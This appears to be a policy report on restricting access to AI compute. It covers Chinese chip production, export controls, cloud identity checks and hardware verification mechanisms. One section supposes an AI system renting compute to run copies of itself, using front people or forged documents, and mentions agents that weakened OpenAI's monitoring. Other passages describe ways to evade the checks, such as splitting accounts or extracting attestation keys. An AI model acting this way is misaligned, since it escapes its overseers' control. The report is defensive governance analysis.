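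Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Nvidia will produce. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The controls on equipment and parts explain much of this gap. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Memory limits production even more. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on foreign parts that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Those companies bought more than 10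 million foreign memory stacks before the memory controls took effect. Epoch AI says that Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of chip wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company.

Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

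Satellite images show the same gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could support, and used Huawei's sales record to judge which chips were inside. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison doesn't measure China's total compute, which is spread over many sites, but the size of the largest sites limits what a Chinese developer could train in any one place.

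Chinese developers have had mixed results with Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but according to Epoch AI it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has not given up on Huawei. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That would be half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would provide about as much compute as the Horinger site. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

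### Did the controls work?

Chip controls have worked fairly well at keeping China behind. Chinese companies have had to buy slower chips or pay smugglers, who may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. By Epoch AI's rough prices, a given amount of arithmetic costs about 3.4 times as much on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as on Nvidia's B300. Memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of inference, costs about the same on both. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete.

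The controls have also worked better further up the supply chain. A smuggler can hide a few servers in a shipment, and dozens of dealers are ready to buy them. EUV machines come only from ASML, which knows all its customers.

The controls have fallen far short of keeping a state below a compute threshold. The Horinger site, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about four days. Huawei's immature software would probably slow it down, but at a quarter of that speed the run would still take only two weeks. All the smuggled chips together could do it in under half a day. A country can have a twenty-fifth of its rival's chip production and still have far more compute than it needs to reach the EU's threshold.

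The controls may also have weakened the chokepoint in the long run. Epoch AI points out that Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help Huawei fix its software. If they succeed, there will be a second supply chain that Washington does not control. That supply chain has its own chokepoints, since Huawei relies heavily on SMIC for fabrication and on CXMT for most of its Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. China's government could oversee those firms as easily as the United States can oversee Nvidia. But both governments would have to enforce a worldwide limit on dangerous training.

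American policy has also allowed chips to reach China. Before April 2025, Nvidia legally sold China H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those exports would be more than four times Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled in the two previous years. Chip controls can restrict China only as much as the US government is willing to, and it has faced constant pressure from companies that want to sell.

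But in November 2026 the US government tightened its controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The government cited the risk of diversion. The rule also restricts some remote use of chips by Chinese companies.

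### Could a smaller group do the same?

A terrorist group, a criminal organisation or a reckless start-up would need far fewer chips than China does. Epoch AI's list includes a student who carried six chips and a broker who arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 300 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in a little over three months. The appliance company's 2,400 chips could reach 10^24 in 12 days and 10^25 in four months. Together they would draw about 3 megawatts before cooling, so they would be much easier to overlook than a site like Horinger.

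Enforcement also concentrates on the biggest shipments. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET study, told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the goal is broadly to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. That goal makes sense for slowing down a country, but a group that needed only one small shipment might never attract attention.

Such a group would still lack much of what made smuggling into China possible. The appliance company's order cost $120 million. The dealers who supply such orders work in a country whose government tolerates them, while a buyer elsewhere might have to hide from its own police as well as from American investigators. The group also couldn't easily turn to Huawei, which has put off selling AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips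 supply* (Shilov, 2026). If China and the United States both enforced a limit, the largest known black market would lose its government protection, and buyers would have far fewer places to get chips.

The group might not need a smuggler, though. A start-up in a country without restrictions could order 2,400 chips, and export controls would give nobody a reason to ask what they were for. To catch the start-up, a government would need to know who holds each large batch of chips after the first sale. The American system tracks this poorly, which is one reason Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location verification.

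## Can cloud companies check customers without watching their work?

A company that cannot buy restricted chips may still be able to rent them. A developer in Shanghai, for example, could open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, upload its code and pay by the hour. Until November 2026, US export controls generally allowed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that the controls did not cover cloud computing and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

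Renting would also suit a start-up or criminal group that wanted a few thousand chips, because a tenant pays only for the hours it uses. The Chinese appliance company on Epoch AI's list, by contrast, ordered $120 million worth of H100s.

Rented chips are easier for a regulator to control than exported ones, which a government can't recall. A cloud company can cut a customer off, and it knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills on that basis.

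### Checking the largest customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are before serving them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

1. The government sets a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.
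2. The provider multiplies each customer's chip-hours by the speed of the chips, which gives a running total in FLOP.
3. Warnings alert the provider when a customer reaches, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing an identity check loses access.
4. To pass the check, a company gives its registration details, its directors and a general reason for needing the compute. It also names anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, with their date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. The provider compares the answers with official registers.
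5. The provider reports any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile, for instance because it is on a sanctions list or has no clear source of funding.

At that threshold, hardly anyone would notice the scheme. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. Purchases that large usually go through a sales team, which already wants to know who will be paying. The provider would not have to read customers' code or data.

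Some of the suggested risk signals have little to do with how much compute a company is using. A provider might report a company because one of its directors has a post at a research institution in a "country of concern", or because large amounts of data travel to and from that country. The first signal could put a scientist under suspicion for having an ordinary university job.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that cloud providers could play. They could secure models against theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers tell the government, and enforce rules by limiting or cutting off access. Providers already do much of the securing and record-keeping for their own purposes. Verification is the role most likely to turn into surveillance, because a provider can't check a claim about a training run without some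 view of the run.

Heim and colleagues propose that the provider should often keep the records until an authority has legal grounds to ask for them. That is better than sending everything to a government database, but the protection depends on how strictly the law limits access. They note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

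### What a provider can work out

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for a month. The provider can calculate from the bill alone that the chips could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and would probably perform about 10^25, at 40 per cent of peak speed. The maximum is the same whether the customer is doing one large training run, a hundred small ones or no training at all. If it is below the legal threshold, the provider can stop checking.

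If an order is above the threshold, the cloud company can also look at how the customer wants the chips connected. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so a developer wants them joined by a fast network. A customer who orders 10,000 closely linked chips is more likely to be training a large model than one who orders the same number in separate servers.

The provider can then look at power use and network traffic, which it already monitors to keep the data centre running. During a large training run, the chips work at a fairly constant rate and the servers exchange data in recognisable patterns, with little traffic to the internet, whereas a chatbot has to keep receiving questions and sending answers. Some providers also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are, which gives a better estimate of the FLOP actually performed. Heim and colleagues warn that measurements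 this detailed could reveal something about the customer's data.

| Evidence | What the provider can learn | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | The most FLOP the customer could have performed | Hardly at all, within one provider |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the work looks like training or inference, and roughly how large it is | Yes, but probably at a cost in efficiency |
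| Activity of the chips' cores and memory | A closer estimate of the type and size of the work | Yes, but probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, data and training settings | What the model is learning and how | Providers do not normally have access |

Telling training from inference in this way is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, using data from more than 3,000 jobs in the MIT Supercloud Dataset. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so real customers would be harder to classify, especially those with something to hide.

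Even 95 per cent accuracy might not be good enough. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 large customers were doing training runs that they should have reported, a classifier that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would correctly flag 19 of them, but it would also flag 49 of the other 980. Nearly three-quarters of the alerts would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing that with the measurements and following up where the two don't match. A mistaken alert would then lead to a question from the provider rather than a report to the government.

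None of these measurements shows what a model is learning. To find out which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, a provider currently has to look at code or data. This would have made it hard to check compliance with the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's order, because a provider could have estimated the FLOP but would have had to take the customer's word about whether the training data was biological. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, might eventually let providers check some of these things without looking at the code or data.

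### From hackers to Chinese tenants

The US government first proposed a KYC rule for cloud companies in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal carried out parts of two presidential orders. President Trump's, from January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers to combat hackers. President Biden's later AI order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models.

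The resulting proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, providers would have had to track the identities of all their customers, verify those of the foreign ones and make sure that foreign resellers ran similar programmes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* called its definition of covered services, which included storage and networking as well as processing, "intentionally expansive". Only the duty to report AI training depended on the size of the model, so a foreign student renting a small server for a website could have needed an identity check.

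The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal lacked a "coherent and rational scope" and ignored "market realities" about which companies have access to customer information. The department has not finalised the rule, and AGORA's database of AI laws still lists it as proposed (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).

Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition of selling chips to China. The government had previously presumed it would refuse applications to export H200-class chips there, but under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) it began to review them case by case. The exporter must describe how the buyer will keep military users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also list any intended remote users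 that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

The rule sets no minimum size for a remote user, so a complete list from a Chinese cloud company, whose customers are mostly in China, could include most of its customers for those chips. The buyer must also promise not to share the parameters of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless the bureau agrees. To keep that promise, a cloud company would have to know what its customers did with their models after training. The bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications, but it depends on Chinese companies for much of the information.

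The export rule in force since 19 November 2026 also deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, by controlling the supply of hardware. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Any cloud company that wants more American chips has a strong reason to find out who owns its customers.

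A customer's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its ownership chain. If a Beijing company owns a Cayman Islands company that owns a customer in Singapore, the customer counts as Chinese. A start-up headquartered in Toronto with no parent company doesn't count as Chinese, however many chips it rents and whatever it trains on them. A provider can apply this test using ownership records, without looking at customers' work. But the test is designed for competition with China and would do nothing about a reckless developer in Toronto.

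*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. A Chinese video app could therefore rent a large cluster without a licence if it used the chips to choose which clips people see, but it would need a licence to train a chatbot on them. The invoice would look the same in both cases, so the data centre would have to trust the customer or learn something about the workload to tell them apart.

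### How much is 12 million units?

The rule applies above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

TPP measures how fast the hardware is, while the thresholds in AI laws measure how much computing goes into a training run, so comparing them requires an assumption about how long the customer keeps the chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a fortieth of California's.

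| Training threshold | Time to reach it with 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (Biden's order, biological models) | 4 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | about a year |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | about 10 years |

A Chinese company could therefore stay just below the November threshold and still, in less than six weeks, pass the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It could also keep going, because the rule limits how much capacity the data centre provides at once and has no running total like the one in Egan and Heim's scheme.

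Individuals fall far below this level. Someone who rents a server with eight H100s for a weekend uses about 1 per cent of the threshold's capacity and performs about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That server would take about a century to reach the EU's threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 760 H100s would cost about $3.3 million for 90 days. This is a business expense, but many companies that will never train a frontier model could afford it.

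The threshold also appears to apply to the data centre as a whole, so ten Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each could together exceed it. Morrison Foerster considers the method of adding up capacity a key issue for companies to raise before public comments close on 19 January 2027.

### How monitoring compute becomes monitoring customers

A provider that records a customer's identity, owners and chip-hours is monitoring only compute, but it starts monitoring the customer's work when it has to find out what the customer is making. The recommendation exemption and the January conditions on trained models already push providers towards monitoring work, as do the ways customers can avoid a simple check.

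The easiest way to evade customer checks is to split the work between several accounts. A provider can look for accounts that share a payment card, an owner or a pattern of use, but it has a harder time spotting a customer that also rents from other companies. The November rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as a unit, but a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators without anyone needing a licence. Those 3,500 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 12 weeks. Whether the company could use them for a single training run depends on how well training works across distant sites.

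Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run among providers is impractical at the frontier. If the threshold is just above today's largest runs and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers, and few are large enough. That argument is good for thresholds near the frontier but much weaker for low ones. A developer that needs only twice the threshold can split its work among three providers, and many more companies can rent out a few hundred chips than tens of thousands.

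Providers could catch more of this by comparing customer lists. But antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and a shared database would expose many innocent customers. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. It would work best if customers used the same name with each provider.

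Shell companies make that less likely, which is why KYC rules ask for owners as well as company names. Resellers create a different problem, because a data centre operator may rent 5,000 chips to a smaller cloud company and know nothing about that company's hundreds of customers. The operator can ask the reseller for their names, but this gives information about small customers to a company they have never dealt with. Or it can trust the reseller to do its own checks, which a dishonest reseller would skip.

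Egan and Heim worried that strict American rules would send customers to countries with weaker ones, which is partly why they advised against a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds. The November rule partly addresses this problem by applying to American chips wherever they are. Stan reports that the government may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

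Privacy probably depends most on where the threshold is set. The United States has already lowered its threshold once. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that the government never enforced. It exempted shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient each year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s and more than twice the November figure. The two rules cover different activities, so the comparison is rough. But Egan and Heim also expected that a KYC threshold might have to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. If it fell to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, a university lab that rented one eight-chip server for five weeks would have to go through the check. The provider still wouldn't read anyone's data, but it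 would collect home addresses from many people who had nothing to do with frontier AI.

Cloud KYC also depends on the provider and the customer being separate companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. Even when the companies are separate, the provider may own part of the developer and profit from its success. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps direct inspections in such cases.

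### Could an AI system rent compute for itself?

In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute, for instance to run copies of itself. They suggest that providers verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. An AI system is not one, so an identity check ought to stop it from opening an account in its own name.

A check that applied only to large customers would probably miss an AI system renting enough hardware to run one copy of itself. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 can run on 16 H100s, about 2 per cent of the November threshold. In a year, those chips would do only about a fiftieth of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold. To catch such a system, providers would have to check everyone who rented a server or two. The 2024 proposal came closer to this than any rule since, but it would have required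 verification only for foreign customers.

Universal checks would not be reliable either. An AI system with money could pay somebody with genuine documents to open an account. It might also forge documents. Heim and colleagues note that websites already claim to use neural networks to make convincing pictures of fake identity cards, and the same technique might work for business records.

Many AI agents would not need a false identity, because the companies using them have already given them access to a cloud account. If an agent at a software company ordered 16 more chips than it should have, the provider would see an order from a customer it had already verified. The AI agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were doing tasks the company had given them, so a check on OpenAI's identity would not have helped. Spending limits and a rule that a person must approve new machines would be more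 useful. The company can set both without telling the provider anything about its work.

Identity checks would still make it harder for an AI system to act alone. It would need a person or company to front for it, and investigators would have a name to start from. Once they knew which account the system was using, the provider could close that account immediately. But providers can't currently search for a particular model across all their customers without looking at code or data. If the system had copies running in twenty small accounts with different cloud companies, closing one account would not stop the other copies.

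## Can chips prove compliance without exposing their users?

A cloud company's records can show who rents its chips, but they can't show where a smuggled server ended up, and they reveal little about what those customers are training. Some engineers want the hardware to supply that information. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or server that reports on, proves or limits how people use it. The simplest would confirm a chip's approximate location, while the most ambitious would show that a training run had followed a rule without revealing the model or the data.

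Nearly all of these mechanisms need a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. A smuggler who copies the secret key can use an ordinary computer to impersonate the chip.

### Timing a signal

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how signal timing can be used to verify a chip's location. "Landmark" servers in known places send the chip a signal and measure how long it takes to respond. The signal can include a random number that the chip has to sign, which stops the owner from preparing an answer in advance.

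Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be no further away than

maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose Nvidia has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply from it after 5 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could make that round trip only if the chip were within 750 kilometres of Singapore. This rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and the Chinese mainland. Light travels about two-thirds as fast in optical fibre, which would put the chip within 500 kilometres, but a careful operator would use the larger figure because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

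The operator can infer much less from a slow reply. If it took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away, or in Johor behind a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so they can't make a distant chip look close. By contrast, people can fake GPS signals, which also often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers notes.

Timing works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out a Chinese location. The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign its answer, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance.

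The landmark's operator learns the chip's identity, network address and response time. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the method does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which helped to launch the idea, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

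The easiest way to defeat the check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A server that doesn't respond could be in a Chinese data centre, a warehouse or a scrapyard, and someone has to go and find out which. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that a chip in Singapore could be used by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to use location checks to enforce rules on renting chips, but a weaker objection to using them against smuggling, because smugglers move the chips themselves to China.

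### Pings or inspectors?

CSET compared five categories of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, analysis of the networks a chip connects to, and timed signals, or "pings". A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable to qualify.

Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. A dishonest owner asked for video could, for example, film somebody else's servers.

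The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each of the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The result therefore doesn't depend on one favourable set of assumptions, although it comes from a model rather than a trial against real smugglers.

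Pings aren't necessarily good enough to rely on just because they came out ahead in that comparison. CSET warns that their shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date", and it calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", which is less optimistic than the IAPS estimate. It recommends sending inspectors to follow up the leads that pings produce. It would also let companies choose their own method at first, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security could see what worked before requiring a specific one.

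CSET also wants one organisation to keep a register of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. This would close the gap that let buyers disappear from view after the first sale. The register would list serial numbers, addresses and owners, most of them companies, so it would reveal very little about individuals.

### Licences that run out

A time-limited licence goes further than a location check, because a chip without a valid one stops working or slows down. One version would work like this:

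1. The chip produces a random number, and the owner sends it to a licensing body with the chip's identity.
2. The licensing body decides whether the owner is entitled to continue. If so, it signs a message allowing that chip to perform a fixed number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature. It also checks that the message contains the new random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.
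4. A counter on the chip falls as it works. When the counter reaches zero, the owner needs another licence.

The chip does not have to be online, because the owner could carry the messages on a memory stick. The licensing body learns which chip the owner wants to keep using and roughly how much work it has done, but nothing about the model.

The smaller each allowance, the sooner a regulator can stop a dangerous run. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a week. If each licence covered a week's work, as under Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures, a developer with that many chips that lost its licence could still perform at most about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold. With monthly licences, it could perform the full amount.

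Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes several ways to build the counter. James Petrie's design scatters small security blocks across the chip, each of which can independently shut off essential circuits. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but all of them would be physically exposed. A cheaper option is to adapt the H100's existing counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because those counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them.

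None of this is close to general use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If they started today, it would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Plan A's fictional deal comes earlier, in 2029, although its inspectors could begin with equipment attached to the outside of the servers.

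A simpler restriction needs no licensing body. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting how many AI chips an owner can connect to one another. The hardware could enforce that limit locally without reporting anything. But it could also restrict a weather model as well as a dangerous training run, because the limit depends only on how many chips are connected and not on what they compute.

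### A signed statement about software

Attestation lets a chip or server prove which software it has loaded. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software. The hash changes if anyone alters the software. A checker sends a random number, and the machine signs it together with the hashes. The checker then uses the manufacturer's certificate to verify the signature and compares the hashes with a list of known software.

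Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported this since the H100. It has an ordinary commercial use. Before sending any data to a rented server, a bank can check that the cloud company has not tampered with the machine. The checker receives the machine's identity and the hashes, and does not need to see what the bank does next.

Using attestation to enforce rules on AI is harder. A hash identifies software the checker already knows, but developers change their training code constantly. If a regulator accepted only listed programs, developers would have to submit each new version for approval, which would expose the code they wanted to protect. A better approach is to attest to a small, published monitoring program. The developer's private code would run underneath it, and the monitor would report only an agreed fact, such as the total FLOP.

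A Chinese video app can rent a large cluster without a licence as long as it uses the cluster only to recommend clips. An auditor could examine the app's recommendation program once and record its hash. The data centre could then check that the app was still running that program without seeing the code or anyone's viewing history. No cloud company offers this service to regulators yet. Somebody would also have to decide how thoroughly the auditor should look for a hidden training program.

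The other problem is that attestation is usually meant to protect a customer from outsiders, whereas a regulator needs protection from the machine's owner, who can open it up. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted attestation keys from up-to-date server processors and showed that the attack could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips. A large cloud company might never try this because it has a reputation to lose, but a smuggler would.

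Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into if inspectors can tell when somebody has tried. International nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle when they put seals on equipment. But somebody has to inspect the seals, so even good cryptography doesn't remove the need for visits.

### Proving what a training run did

A regulator may want to know how a developer trained a model, as well as how much compute it used. A cloud company's bills can't show how the model was trained, which was the problem with the biological models in President Biden's order. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to find out.

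While a developer trains a model, firmware on its chips occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's parameters and stores a hash of it. The developer keeps the training data, the settings and regular copies of the parameters. Inspectors later choose some chips at random, read their hashes and ask the developer for the records that account for them. A computer then repeats short stretches of the training, each starting from one saved copy. If each stretch ends very close to the next copy, the records are probably genuine, and the computer can check the data and the total FLOP against the rules.

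Inspectors wouldn't need to look at every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a prohibited run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the company used 5,000 chips, a sample of 60 would give about the same chance. The calculation holds only if the firmware recorded the run and inspectors know about all 100,000 chips, so Shavit's scheme also needs monitoring of the supply chain.

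The hashes alone reveal nothing useful about the model. The full records are extremely valuable, so Shavit suggests checking them on computers that both the developer and the inspector trust, and releasing only the result. Such a facility would be hard to build, because a company would be handing its most important secrets to a site that its rivals' governments might help run.

The check must also tolerate the slight numerical differences that arise when the same training is repeated on different chips, without leaving room for forged records. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training, on-chip metering and built-in enforcement among the least mature mechanisms, and points out that an international treaty would need these most. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP, an American think tank, recommended hardware testbeds, prize competitions, a fully verifiable data centre and prototypes,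 which would not be needed if the technology were mature.

### One processor for many rules

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a more general design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would put a second processor, the "guarantee processor", next to the AI chip and seal both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. According to Ansari, this processor would monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip.

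The parties to an agreement would write a rule as software and load it onto the guarantee processor. A rule might allow any work until a training run reached 10^25 FLOP and then require the developer to pass a safety test before continuing. The processors in a cluster would compare their counts to avoid counting the same work twice. They could block a run that broke the rule, or issue a signed statement for a run that complied.

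In principle, this could be the most private of the designs. The guarantee processor has access to everything, but it could keep all of it inside the enclosure and release only a single yes or no. The same hardware, loaded with a different rule, could send out every question a user asked, so its privacy depends on who can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues want the whole system to be open source so that owners and rival governments can read the rules and test the design.

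Nobody sells an AI chip with a guarantee processor. Ansari notes that the published work had not established how much the processor would slow the AI chip, which matters because all the chip's traffic would have to go through the processor. It would also be a single point of failure, although one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks.

| Mechanism | What leaves the chip | Who can read it | How close it is |
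|---|---|---|---|
| Location pings | Identity, signed reply and its timing | Operator of the landmark servers | Software versions look feasible now |
| Time-limited licences | Identity and a request for more computing | Licensing body | Probably 2032 or later for wide use |
| Attestation | Identity and hashes of the software | Anyone the owner allows to check | On sale, but not for enforcing AI rules |
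| Proofs about training | Hashes of the model during training | Inspectors; the full records go to a trusted facility | Research |
| Flexible guarantees | Whatever the loaded rule permits, possibly one yes or no | The parties to the rule | Research |

### How little can the checker learn?

A regulator enforcing export controls usually needs to know which country a chip is in, not its address. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports tracking, as wanting exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A system could do that with a few landmarks per region and one ping a month. More landmarks and hourly pings would reveal when a company moved its servers or switched them off, which might help a competitor or an enemy planning air strikes.

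An even less intrusive check would test whether machines are still together, without identifying the country they are in. An engineer interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check whether their original neighbours are still there. The checker doesn't learn exactly where the machines are. This would catch a smuggler who removed 50 servers from a cluster, but not one who took the whole cluster.

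Privacy also depends on where the calculation happens. The operator of a central server sees the timing of every reply and can build up a history of each chip. CNAS instead recommends features that would let the owner prove that a chip is not in China. The chip could time its own signals to the landmarks, work out whether it could be in China and sign only the answer. But the regulator would have to trust the clock and software on a machine in the owner's possession, so a central server is safer when the owner is a suspected smuggler. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would keep the data away from Nvidia, but a Malaysian customer might not see an operator certified by Washington as neutral.

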